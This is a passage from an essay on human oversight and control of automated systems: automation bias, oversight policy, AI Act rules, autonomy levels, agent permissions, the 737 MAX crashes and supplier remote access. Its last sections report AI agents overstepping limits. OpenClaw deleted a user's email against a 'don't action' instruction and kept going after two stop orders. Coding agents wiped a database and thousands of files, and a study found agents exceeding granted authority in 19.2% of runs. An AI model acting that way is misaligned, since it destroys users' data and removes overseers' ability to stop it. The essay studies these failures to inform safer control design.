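| Training and exercises | The clerk regularly processes invoices without the agent |
| Workload and scheduling | The clerk takes compulsory breaks and rotates between tasks |
| Role design | The clerk has the right expertise and no incentive to approve more payments |

Friction has the most direct experimental support. Buçinca and colleagues tested "cognitive forcing", which makes people think before they accept an AI system's advice, and found that it reduced overreliance. But people rated it less favourably than easier designs, as Islam and colleagues note, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction may remove it. The experiment also concerned separate decisions made with an AI aid, whereas a clerk who is asked the same probing question 200 times a day may learn to answer it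 without thinking.

Decision design could reduce that burden. A clerk who spends 30 seconds checking each of 200 invoices needs 100 minutes of sustained attention, but only 10 minutes if just 20 invoices need approval. However, nobody will check a fraudulent invoice that meets the conditions for automatic payment. Mitchell and colleagues report no trial showing that this arrangement helps people catch more of an agent's errors, and they leave the evaluation of their proposals to future research.

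The case for practice is older but mostly indirect. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or having them practise on a simulator. Drivers who had already experienced a takeover responded faster, which fits this advice, as does the performance of call workers who had learned the job without a risk score. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so Bainbridge recommended that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies, not specific responses. The best automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

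A firm can plant errors to get direct evidence of a reviewer's attention, but a small test can mislead. If the firm plants three errors, a clerk who catches only half of all errors has a one in eight chance of catching all three. Bainbridge warned that artificially raising a computer's failure rate to keep operators alert would make them distrust it. A firm might avoid this by telling clerks that some errors are tests, though clerks might then look for tests instead of fraud. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance and that managers could use the results to judge employees' performance.

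Making reviewers accountable for their decisions may also help. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite earlier research in which social accountability reduced automation bias. Breaks and rotation could plausibly reduce fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues report no test of either with people supervising agents.

None of these measures helps when a failure develops faster than a person can respond. Bainbridge advised engineers to install a reliable automatic response for failures that unfold within a few seconds, whatever it cost. If they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

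## Why the level of human control should be agreed, and how it is set

Engineers who follow Bainbridge's advice still have to decide what each machine may do alone and what a person may change or stop. If nobody discusses this, the manufacturer's default settings decide it. An agreed level of control is a division of authority that the people involved settle before use and know about. The case for having one rests on four claims:

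1. Evidence about a new system is incomplete.
2. People who bear its risks have a claim to some means of correcting it.
3. Human control can prevent a material share of its failures.
4. The right amount of control depends on the stakes, the time available and people's competence, and makers, operators, regulators and affected people may judge these differently.

The claims about evidence, risk and prevention are reasons to keep some human control, and the claim about disagreement is a reason to agree on how much before anyone depends on the system.

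### What testing can show

A record without failures sets only a rough upper limit on how often a system fails. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent cases with no failure, one can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that an invoice agent makes serious errors on fewer than one invoice in a million would therefore take about three million invoices without a serious error. The rule also assumes that future invoices will resemble the past ones and that nobody changes the software.

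Space systems are even harder to test. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) points out that engineers cannot fully reproduce the conditions of space on Earth. A trial in orbit is expensive, and a collision there could create debris that causes further collisions.

This argument may apply too broadly, because evidence about people is also incomplete. If incomplete evidence always justified supervision, nobody would work alone. Yet an employer lets a new clerk pay suppliers after a few weeks, and a short driving test is enough for a licence.

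However, we can conclude more from a little evidence about a person than from the same amount about a machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that older ways of rating space technology assumed a human controller who had values and understood context. A driving examiner can assume that a learner who stops for a pedestrian in a red coat will also stop for one in a blue coat, but cannot safely assume the same of software. Copies of a program also share faults, so a fault in a popular agent could cause the same wrong payment at thousands of firms on the same morning, whereas one clerk's misreading affects only that clerk's work. These differences justify more caution with a new system, but not permanent supervision, since better evidence would be a reason to relax controls imposed because the evidence was weak.

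### Who has a claim to correct a system

A cyclist who shares the road with a driverless car bears some of its risk, and so seems entitled to some protection against its mistakes. The cyclist wants to avoid being hit, so if a stop button for passengers causes more collisions than it prevents, the cyclist is better off without the button.

Designers sometimes add controls that work against safety. In *Robot, Take the Joystick*, by Smith, Mott and Williams, five professionals in space robotics described how their companies choose a level of autonomy. One company let people abort its robot's operations to increase trust, although the interviewee thought a badly timed abort could increase the risk to the whole operation. Another interviewee gave astronauts a role that the mission did not really require, so that they would feel involved.

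The cyclist's claim is to a safeguard against the maker's mistakes. A promise of safety is not enough, because the evidence behind it is incomplete and the maker may be wrong. Someone who answers to the people at risk must therefore have the power to correct the system. Not everyone needs an override button, and an override that makes accidents more likely would not satisfy the claim. A regulator who can take the cars off the road may protect the cyclist better than any passenger could.

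### Systems that outperform their supervisors

Human control is most obviously useful when something breaks. *Research and Education Towards Smart and Sustainable World* (Riekki and Mämmelä, 2021) lists cases in which people may need to step in: a part with no backup fails, sensors contradict each other, the design has a flaw, or an autonomous vehicle loses its connection to the infrastructure around it. A supervisor can help in these cases without being better than the machine at its normal job.

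But the machine is often working normally and is better at the task than its supervisor. Green (2022) surveyed 41 policy documents in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. Like Bainbridge's operators, agency staff have to check a system that their employer adopted because it outperforms them.

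A short calculation shows why this matters more as systems improve. Let e be the share of cases in which the system is wrong, c the share of those errors that a reviewer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs that the reviewer spoils. Review reduces the number of errors only if

ec > (1 − e)f

If the system is wrong in 2% of cases and the reviewer corrects half of those errors, f has to stay below about 1%. If the next version is wrong in 0.2% of cases, the limit falls to about 0.1%. A reviewer who improved the old version's results could therefore make the new version's results worse while being just as careful. The formula treats all errors as equally bad, so it undervalues a reviewer who makes a few needless changes but catches the most serious errors.

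Green's evidence suggests that reviewers often oversee algorithms poorly. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. When judges in the United States override algorithms that assess defendants, they frequently do so to detain people whom the algorithm recommended releasing. They also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining the algorithm to its users doesn't reliably help, because explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations.

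These findings concern only human oversight as Green defines it, which is a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. This definition excludes spending limits set in advance. Even for predictions, the results are mixed. Call workers in Allegheny County often acted correctly when the risk score was too low, probably because they had heard the call themselves.

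Human control therefore prevents a material share of failures in some arrangements but not in others. It is most likely to do so when the supervisor has information that the system lacks and enough time to use it. When a system outperforms its reviewers and they see only the same data, case-by-case review is probably the wrong form of control. People can still set limits, watch the overall results and decide whether to keep using the system. Green similarly recommends leaving decisions mainly or entirely to an algorithm when they need little discretion and rigorous testing has justified confidence in the algorithm.

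### How oversight rules shift blame

Green also argues that a rule requiring human oversight can do more harm than no rule, because it makes a bad system look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a tool that scores a defendant's risk, as long as they exercised their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this contradictory, because if the score never changes a sentence, courts have no reason to use it, and if it does, the court's worries about errors and due process remain.

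Agencies can exploit the same ambiguity. The Austrian Public Employment Service promoted an algorithm for deciding what help to give job seekers as objective and precise. In response to public concern, the agency called it merely a "second opinion" that its staff would review.

Oversight can also move the blame to people with little power. In Detroit, police arrested a Black man because of a wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the technology blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief later blamed sloppy investigative work. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green agrees that they could have investigated more thoroughly. But the department's leaders had chosen the technology, and the detective had no say in that choice. The technology had known problems with Black faces, and the chief had said that it was wrong 96% of the time.

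A nominal reviewer can also give a company legal advantages. European data protection law restricts significant decisions that rest solely on automated processing, so adding a person may seem to exempt a decision. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) describe how the EU's Court of Justice limited this loophole in a case about the German credit-scoring company Schufa. Under the ruling, a decision can still count as automated if the person making it "draws strongly" on the system's output. Züger and colleagues also warn that some organisations include people specifically so that someone else can take the liability.

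Green's critique is convincing against rules that accept any human reviewer as a safeguard, but weaker against an agreement that also specifies what proof the reviewers must provide and who answers for the design. Green's alternative, institutional oversight, is itself a way to reach such an agreement. Before adopting an algorithm for high-stakes decisions, an agency would publish a report that justifies the choice and gives evidence that people can oversee the algorithm. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Researchers would test the algorithm with members of the public and then with practitioners, and the agency would keep monitoring how staff use it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance technology, which city departments may not use until the city council has discussed their report in public and approved it.

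One part of the critique applies even when human control is effective. Green argues that good oversight could make an unjust system harder to oppose, because the system's defenders could point to how well the oversight works. For example, a city might be wrong to use facial recognition for surveillance even if the system's reviewers made no mistakes. An agreement about control is fair only if the parties are free to decide that no amount of control would make the system acceptable.

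### Settling the level before use

People differ in how much control they want even when they have similar backgrounds. Before the OpenClaw study, *Assistant or Actor?*, the researchers surveyed 64 students, most of them in computer science, about delegating to automated systems. 42% were comfortable sharing control, 33% preferred mostly manual control with occasional help, and only 6% preferred to delegate fully. A group that included manufacturers, regulators and cyclists would probably disagree more, since they have different things to lose.

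An emergency is a bad time to resolve such differences. The World Economic Forum's *When machines can make mid-flight decisions* (2026) describes a hypothetical autonomous air taxi over a city. A thunderstorm blocks its route, its communications are failing and another aircraft enters the same corridor. The onboard AI, a remote operator and air traffic control might each be able to choose a new route. If nobody has settled which of them has the authority, they may give conflicting instructions or wait for each other.

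A rule that works in calm weather may be dangerous in conditions nobody foresaw. An agreement can allow for this by settling who decides instead of what they must decide. The World Economic Forum proposes defining which decisions the system may make alone, which need human confirmation, and which it may make in an emergency for people to review afterwards. It also proposes checking whether a permission is still valid when the weather, the data or the software changes. These proposals are not existing international rules.

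A more troubling objection is that the parties are unequal. The manufacturer knows the system best and has the most money at stake, while the cyclist may never hear about the negotiations. An agreement could give the manufacturer's preferences a legitimacy they don't deserve, much as Green fears. But without an agreement, the manufacturer sets the level alone. Public review at least gives weaker parties a chance to object, and it doesn't require unanimity, since a regulator or an elected council can make the final decision. Negotiation can also delay a system that is much safer than the people it would replace. Each month of delay then means accidents that the system could have prevented, so the parties may need an interim level with a review date.

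### What the law requires

Current rules differ in who decides the level of human control, what authority people keep and what proof they must see first. The table compares an EU law on AI, a US military policy and a British law on vehicles.

| Rules | Who settles the level | Authority that people keep | Proof before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Lawmakers set the requirement; providers and deployers choose the measures | Ignoring, overriding or reversing an output, and stopping the system | The provider shows that the system meets the Act's requirements |
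| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version), autonomous weapons | Senior defence officials | Commanders and operators exercise judgement over the use of force | Realistic testing, with reviews before development and before fielding |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Ministers, after consulting industry and road users | A user in the car who can take over, or a licensed company that oversees the journey | Evidence that the car drives safely and legally without a human monitor |

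The European Commission's *Article 14*, part of the AI Act, requires providers, who develop high-risk systems or have them developed, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. They must enable overseers to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, decide not to use the system, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or similar means. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, who use the systems, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Together, the two articles address several ways in which people can have control in name only.

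Article 14 is weaker on proof, because it does not require a trial showing that overseers catch a particular share of errors. It requires that they be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, but Green cites research in which the bias persisted despite training and explicit instructions to verify the system's output.

Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each missed half of all false matches and their mistakes were independent, only a quarter of false matches would get past both. But the two people may look at the same blurred photograph and make the same mistake. EU or national lawmakers may waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A case like the one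 in Detroit could fall under that exception.

These obligations do not apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, an amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the deadlines. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a regularly updated timeline, lists the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulined products. Late technical standards are one reason for the delay. By October 2026, the European standards bodies had published only one, on quality management.

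Directive 3000.09 requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". What counts as appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation, and the directive does not require a person to approve each attack. Some human-supervised defensive systems are exempt from the directive's senior review, including ones that intercept attacks too fast for a person to handle individually. Civilians who might be near a target have no part in the decision.

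The Automated Vehicles Act requires ministers to consult organisations that represent road users when they write the safety principles, which brings more of the affected people into the process. The principles must aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. While an authorised car is driving itself, the person in the driver's seat is generally not liable for how it drives, though they may have to respond to a request to take over. This matches responsibility to authority better than holding a driver responsible for the software's steering. In 2025 the government set the second half of 2027 as its target for the full scheme. The United States has no equivalent national approval. Manufacturers certify their own cars against federal safety standards, and states such as California use permits to decide where driverless cars may operate.

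### Levels that change during use

An agreement can fix the level of control or let it change during the work. A £500 limit on an invoice agent's payments is fixed if the clerk who supervises the agent cannot raise it. This makes the agent's authority easy to predict, but an urgent £510 invoice must wait for someone who can raise the limit. With adjustable control, the operator chooses the level during use, as a driver does by switching motorway assistance on and off. In mixed-initiative control, the machine can change the level too.

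Adjustable control works well only if operators choose the right level at the right time. Desai and colleagues studied this in 2012 with people who could switch a robot between driving itself and assisting them. *Trust, Shared Understanding and Locus of Control in Mixed-Initiative Robotic Systems* (Chiou, McCabe and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the robot became reliable again after a bad period, Desai's participants took longer to return to autonomy than they had taken to abandon it. This caution may be sensible if a crash would be much worse than a slow journey, but it means the level of control can lag behind changes in the robot's reliability. The effect of poor reliability on trust also became less noticeable over time.

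Chiou and colleagues compared adjustable with mixed-initiative control in a simulated disaster. Twenty people from the University of Birmingham steered a wheeled robot to a victim and back, five times each. They could drive it with a joypad or click on a destination and let it navigate there itself. Ten of them had adjustable control, which meant that they alone decided when to switch between these modes. The other ten had mixed-initiative control, so the software could also switch, and it did so when the robot was moving much less effectively than expected of an ideal planner. On each run, the researchers disrupted the robot's sensors for 30 seconds and, at another time, distracted the operator for 30 seconds with a puzzle about rotated shapes.

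| Average rating out of 5 | Operator switches: first run | Operator switches: last run | Either switches: first run | Either switches: last run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 4.35 | 4.55 | 4.60 | 4.90 |
| Confidence in oneself | 4.15 | 4.70 | 3.75 | 4.50 |
| Shared understanding | 4.25 | 4.70 | 4.15 | 4.80 |

All three ratings rose significantly when either side could switch, and none did when only the operator could. Chiou and colleagues suggest that a robot that takes the initiative gives people more chances to become familiar with it. But the data do not establish that mixed initiative builds trust faster. Trust rose by 0.30 points in one group and 0.20 in the other, a tiny gap for groups of ten people. A significant rise in only one group does not show that the groups differed. Average trust did not differ significantly between them, and both started close to the top of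 the scale.

The study gives a reason to explain the rules for switching in advance. In the mixed-initiative group, participants who reported a better shared understanding with the robot switched modes less often (a correlation of −0.66) and finished sooner (−0.72). These figures come from ten people, who may have reported better understanding because their runs went well. All participants had 20 to 25 minutes of training, and an alarm, a spoken message and a notice on the screen announced every switch. Without such training and announcements, a robot that took over by itself could easily cause the confusion about authority that an agreement should prevent.

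### Widening autonomy as evidence grows

A team may also start with low autonomy and raise it as the system proves reliable. Several of the professionals whom Smith and colleagues interviewed planned to do this with new robots. One expected people to do much of the work on the first mission, which would supply data for automating later ones.

Hobbs and colleagues, who include staff from NASA and the US Air Force's research laboratory, propose a formal version of this approach. They adapt NASA's technology readiness levels, which rate a technology's maturity from 1 to 9, into separate scales for autonomy and trust. The autonomy level depends on how well engineers have tested the system, how realistic the conditions were, how finished the software is and how well operators can work with it. The trust level depends on who finds the system's performance acceptable and understandable. Level 1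 requires the designer to accept the concept. Level 3 requires a tester to be satisfied, level 5 an operator in a simulation, and level 7 an operator in real use. Level 9 requires the whole community of operators to accept and understand the system's performance, including in conditions known to cause errors.

Keeping the scales apart exposes overtrust in an immature system and undertrust in a mature one.

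Hobbs and colleagues describe several ways to gather evidence without taking the full risk:

- The system decides what it would do but does not act, and operators check its decisions. NASA introduced AEGIS, software that plans scientific observations, by letting it carry out more and more of the planning steps before it finally made observations.
- Separate software stops the system near a limit. On the Mars rover Curiosity, it checks the rover's state eight times a second during a drive and halts the rover if, for example, it tilts too far.
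- Engineers test a dangerous manoeuvre at a safe distance. Two satellites can practise flying one kilometre apart while they are really 50 kilometres apart, because each receives false data about the other's position.

An invoice agent could begin in the same way, by proposing payments for a clerk to make. By the 3/n rule, the firm would need 3,000 proposals without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate of such errors was below 0.1%. It would also need someone to check the proposals independently, because if the clerk approved everything, even a poor agent would appear to make no errors.

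The levels are an incomplete basis for an agreement. They specify no maximum failure rate or minimum number of trials, so two teams could reasonably assign the same system to different levels. The trust scale covers designers, testers and operators but not other people who bear the risk. It also measures whether people accept a system, which can differ from whether they should. Hobbs and colleagues expect the criteria to need more research. An agreement based on the levels would also need to specify when to reduce autonomy, for example after a major software update makes part of the old evidence irrelevant.

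### Permission settings for AI agents

For an AI agent, the level of control usually takes the form of permissions. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths at which an agent can act without a request. It can prepare material in the background, suggest something for the user to review, or carry out an action without further confirmation. The same user may want different depths for different tasks. A software developer might let an agent edit test code freely but insist on reviewing changes to the application itself.

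An agent can damage a user's trust by acting at a depth the user did not want, even if it does the task correctly. In a study of 30 participants based on written scenarios, Oh and colleagues found that trust fell sharply when this happened.

*Assistant or Actor?* reports a similar reaction, which it calls "delegation regret", among the 20 students who used OpenClaw. The researchers conclude that the regret came from the agent exceeding its authority, not from its errors. After the email task, all 20 students commented that the agent had sent the message without asking, and 18 wanted a preview, though most thought the email was adequate or good. In the scheduling task, eight were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, even though the schedule was useful.

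The evidence for a breach of authority is weaker than the researchers suggest. The email task required students to draft and send a message to a professor. One student acknowledged telling the agent to send it but still thought a person should review it first. The agent had arguably done what its user asked. Errors may also have contributed to the students' concerns, since the email task had the lowest success rating of the five, at 3.70 compared with 4.30 to 4.80 for the others. The students were also answering a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited them to mention worries even if they regretted nothing.

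The students more likely wanted to approve the particular email as well as the general task, since telling an agent to write to a professor does not mean accepting whatever it writes. High stakes alone did not seem to create this wish. When the agent checked which file was ready to submit for a grade, the students' wish to approve its actions averaged only 2.40 out of 5, compared with 4.65 for the email. The agent only identified the file, so the student could check it before submitting anything. The researchers think the difference depends on whether an action is irreversible and visible to other people, but they accept that the two tasks also differed in other ways.

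They recommend setting permissions by type of action. An agent might search files without asking, ask once before saving files and remember the answer, and always ask before sending an email. This would limit prompts and the approval fatigue that Mitchell and colleagues describe. But with too many options, users could ignore the details and allow everything or nothing. For most people, the level of control would then depend on the default settings. The study can't show which defaults would suit experienced users, because all the participants were computer science undergraduates who each spent about 45 minutes in the session.

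Software outside the agent also needs to enforce the settings. If "always ask before sending" is only a written instruction, the agent may misread it or lose track of it during a long task. If the mail program holds every message until the user approves it, the agent cannot send one by mistake.

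## How operators lose control against their will

In an involuntary loss of control, the operator wants to direct a system, but a machine, a fault, a broken link or an intruder prevents it. If an agent breaks its instructions, a mail program that holds every message can still protect the user as long as the program itself follows instructions, but sometimes nothing within the operator's reach does.

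Delegation differs from involuntary loss of control because the operator chooses it. A driver who switches on motorway assistance gives up the steering willingly and can take it back. In a planned handover, such as a Level 3 car's request to intervene, control passes between car and driver in a way the driver knew about beforehand. An inattentive driver who misses that request while watching a film has lost track of what the car is doing, but the car would still respond if the driver turned the wheel. A useful test for involuntary loss of control is therefore whether the system would respond if the operator gave a command now.

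Tessier and Dehais (2012), in *Authority Management and Conflict Solving in Human-Machine Systems*, offer more exact terms. They use "authority" for the power to control something, whether or not anyone has given permission, and they define it between two parties over one resource, such as a robot's steering. It comes in three grades:

- With access, a party can use the resource.
- With pre-emptability, a party can also take the resource from the other whenever it needs to.
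- With a control guarantee, a party that has the resource can keep it, because the other cannot take it back.

When one party gains control of a resource, the other loses it. If both have pre-emptability, they can take the resource from each other indefinitely, which Tessier and Dehais warn can be inefficient or even dangerous.

Operators lose control in four main ways. The automation may act against their commands, the communication link may fail, someone with remote access may take control, or a software agent may keep running after being ordered to stop.

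### Two crews and an automatic trim system

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed about 11 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was a Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing had left MCAS, an automatic flight-control function, out of the model's manual and pilot training. MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, when the main wings seemed to meet the air at too steep an angle. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), from Indonesia's transport accident investigators, found that readings from the aircraft's two sensors for this angle differed by about 21 degrees. MCAS relied on the faulty sensor, so it responded as designed to a false reading.

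The pilots had no warning that identified the problem. As the nose lifted off the runway, the captain's control column began to shake, which normally means that the aircraft is close to stalling. Messages then showed that the airspeed readings disagreed, and so did the altitude readings. The captain asked for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, and the first officer took a little over a minute to find it.

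The crew could still turn the aircraft, move the flaps and pull back on the column. They could also use electric trim switches, which stopped MCAS and tilted the stabiliser the other way, but MCAS could start again about five seconds after a pilot released the switch. In Tessier and Dehais's terms, both the crew and MCAS had pre-emptability. MCAS activated 21 times in a little over five minutes. During that time, the captain applied roughly 120 seconds of nose-up trim against 95 seconds of nose-down trim and kept the aircraft near 5,000 feet.

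Sixty-six seconds before the flight recording ended, the captain asked the first officer to take over. KNKT's account of the handover includes no explanation of the trim corrections. The first officer made a brief correction, which left the trim setting at 5.4 units. The table shows the main inputs that followed. A lower setting means more nose-down trim.

| Seconds before the recording ended | Trim input | Setting afterwards | First officer's pull on the column |
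|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Automatic, nose down for 8 seconds | 3.4 | Not given |
| 39 | MCAS, nose down for 3 seconds, then first officer, nose up for 1 second | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 35 | First officer, nose up for 4 seconds | 3.4 | Not given |
| 27 | MCAS, nose down for 8 seconds | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 11 | MCAS, nose down for 4 seconds | 0.3 | 42 kg |

Over this period, the first officer applied about 10 seconds of nose-up trim in all, against about 24 seconds of nose-down trim. The first officer twice said that the aircraft was flying down. The second time, the captain, who was talking to air traffic control, answered that it was OK.

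The crew had more than nine minutes between the first automatic nose-down trim and the end of the recording, but they had to diagnose an unfamiliar fault while correcting the trim several times a minute, reading a checklist and answering the controller.

They also had a pair of cut-out switches that could disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor, but they did not use them. Another crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. FlightGlobal reports that that crew worked through several checklists and regained control by using the switches. KNKT thinks it may have helped that they knew engineers had just worked on the aircraft. The switches guaranteed them control of the stabiliser, because MCAS could not move it with the motor disconnected.

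On 10 March 2019, the guarantee was not enough for the crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302. Boeing had already told 737 MAX operators about the repeated nose-down trim and the cut-out switches. *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*, which summarises the investigation for the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that the flight lasted six minutes and that all 157 people on board died. A sensor failed just after takeoff, the captain's column shook, and MCAS twice drove the nose down. The crew then apparently used the cut-out switches, because the next automatic command did not move the stabiliser.

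The cut-out also disabled the pilots' own electric trim. This left them with a hand-operated wheel, as Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains, while the stabiliser was still tilted well towards nose down. The engines stayed at takeoff thrust, and the aircraft passed its maximum operating speed of 340 knots, which made the wheel harder to turn. SKYbrary says the cockpit recording does not show whether the pilots tried the wheel. But according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, the transcript records both pilots straining at it and saying it was not working.

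For about two and a half minutes, the pilots held the nose up by pulling on their control columns. Then the stabiliser moved slightly in response to two brief electric trim inputs, so its motor must have had power again. About five seconds later, MCAS activated for the last time, and the aircraft went into a dive of up to 40 degrees.

Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have recovered. The Ethiopian investigators blamed MCAS alone and called its activation unrecoverable. NTSB (2022), the US accident investigator, published its comments separately because the Ethiopian report had left them out. It agreed that MCAS began the accident but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and that they used electric trim too little and failed to manage thrust. The French investigators also criticised the crew's actions, including those before MCAS first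 activated.

The Lion Air flight partly supports the American view, because its captain held the aircraft level for minutes with electric trim. But that control was fragile, and the aircraft was lost about a minute after someone else took over. The Ethiopian pilots probably had effective control at first, but they had less as the speed rose. A crew could have saved the aircraft by making the right inputs early. Boeing had assumed that pilots would do so, but had not tested how they would respond to all the alarms together. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it needs both sensors to agree, activates only once in response to a false reading, and never pushes harder than a pilot can counter with the column.

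### Broken links

A remote operator needs a link that carries pictures and readings in one direction and commands in the other, and either direction can fail on its own. An operator who loses the pictures can still send commands but cannot see what they do. If the commands stop getting through, the operator may see a drone flying towards a power line and be unable to steer it away.

Suppose a drone is inspecting a pipeline at 15 metres per second when its link to the operator fails in both directions. The operator sees a frozen image and a position that no longer updates. After 40 seconds the drone could be anywhere within 600 metres of that position. The operator now controls the drone only through the instructions it already holds, and cannot intervene until a link is restored. Meanwhile, the operator can only try to reconnect, switch to another channel if there is one, and warn people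 nearby.

The operator may also not know whether the last command arrived. If the command was to descend 10 metres and only the acknowledgement was lost, sending it again makes the drone descend 20 metres in total. A command to descend to a height of 50 metres is safer, because repeating it changes nothing.

Unlike the pilots of the 737 MAX, a drone operator who loses the link is not struggling against an automated system. Tessier and Dehais point out that a machine may take over a task because its link to the operator is impaired, but also that sometimes no one has authority. No one would have it here if the drone had no instructions for losing its link and kept flying. An unreliable link may cause more confusion than one that fails completely. If the connection returns while the drone is turning for home, an operator who resumes steering at once may undo the turn without knowing why the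 drone began it.

Tessier and Dehais note that remote machines need some autonomy because their operators are far away and cannot always communicate with them. However, the autonomy that protects a drone during a communications outage can also enable it to act against its operator when the link is working.

### Suppliers with remote access

In 2025, Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and its surroundings, tested whether a manufacturer could interfere with its buses. Its engineers put two electric buses inside a mountain to isolate them from outside signals, a new one from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch company VDL.

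Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Yutong bus could receive software updates over the air, while the VDL bus could not. Yutong, the manufacturer, had direct digital access to its bus for updates and diagnostics. This included access to the control system for the battery and power supply, so Ruter concluded that Yutong could "in theory" stop the bus or make it unusable. The cameras had no internet connection and could not send out pictures.

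Ruter's test examined whether Yutong had remote access to the buses, and nobody took control of a bus from its driver. Fortune (2025) reported that the test "showed the manufacturer could remotely turn them off", which is accurate only as a statement about what Yutong was able to do. Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever misused the access or planned to.

Yutong rejected the conclusion. electrive's *Yutong rejects remote control claims over electric buses in Norway* (2025) reports the company's position that software cannot manipulate steering, braking or acceleration, but quotes no evidence from a rival test. That position does not contradict Ruter's main finding, because a bus can lose power while its brakes and steering still work. Another of Yutong's claims is harder to reconcile with the test. Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* reports the company's statement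 that updates need the operator's approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, but Ruter had found a connection to the power system. Yutong may have been describing how it uses its access, while Ruter was describing what the access would allow.

If someone did use it to stop a bus, the driver would probably see what looked like an ordinary breakdown, with the bus losing power or failing to start. According to Yutong, the driver could still steer and brake to a halt. The driver could then call the depot, but the depot might be getting the same call from every other route, because a supplier with access to hundreds of buses could halt much of a city's service at once.

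A transport company delegates access to its supplier because it wants its software kept up to date. The company loses control involuntarily only when the supplier, or an intruder using the supplier's systems, acts against the company's wishes. Before the test, Ruter could not be sure it could stop this. It found that the bus's critical systems had a single connection to the outside, which made them easy to isolate. It also began introducing ways to delay incoming signals and inspect updates before they reached the bus. With these measures, Ruter would guarantee control of the bus instead of relying on the supplier to do so.

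### Agents that carry on after a stop order

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, lost control of a software agent on 23 February 2026. She had connected her email to OpenClaw, the agent that the students in *Assistant or Actor?* also used. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she told it to suggest which messages to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting messages without her approval.

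Yue was watching from her phone. She twice ordered the agent to stop, in different words, but it continued. She then ran to the computer hosting the agent and stopped it by shutting down its processes.

Her messages gave her only nominal control, since they reached the agent but did not change what it did. She had effective control at the computer, so how quickly she could stop the agent depended on how far away she was, and it went on deleting while she ran. If she had been on a train, she might have had no way to stop it.

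The instruction to wait apparently disappeared when the agent compressed its record of the conversation to make room for a large inbox. Yue called this a "rookie mistake". Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the agent had behaved well for weeks on a smaller test inbox. Those weeks were good evidence of how it would handle small inboxes, but not large ones. They also didn't show whether a stop order would work, because Yue had apparently not needed one.

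Almost all the facts come from Yue's own posts, and accounts of the damage differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted Yue's entire inbox, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it tried to delete emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes Yue's screenshots of her orders to stop, which support the central point that the agent did not obey them.

The agent's later account is much weaker evidence. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that when Yue asked whether it remembered her instruction, the agent replied, "Yes, I remember, and I violated it". If the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working record, this reply cannot simply be a memory of disobeying it. The agent may have pieced the answer together from her question and whatever remained of the conversation.

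Other agents have left their users even less time. Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* that the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds in April 2026. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case involving another coding agent, Claude Code. At a steady rate, that is about 466 files a second, so a user who took two seconds to notice and press stop would lose more than 900 files even if the button worked instantly. In both cases the deletion was so fast that a stop order might have come too late, though neither report is evidence that an agent ignored one.

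Agents also exceed their authority when no one has told them to stop. SmarterArticles reports an October 2026 study by researchers at Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon University in which, in 19.2% of thousands of test runs, agents acted outside the authority their users had granted. This figure doesn't measure how often users lose control, because a user might easily have stopped many of those agents, and it depends on which tasks the researchers chose. But it suggests that users will need to give stop orders fairly often.

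### Operators who miss the conflict

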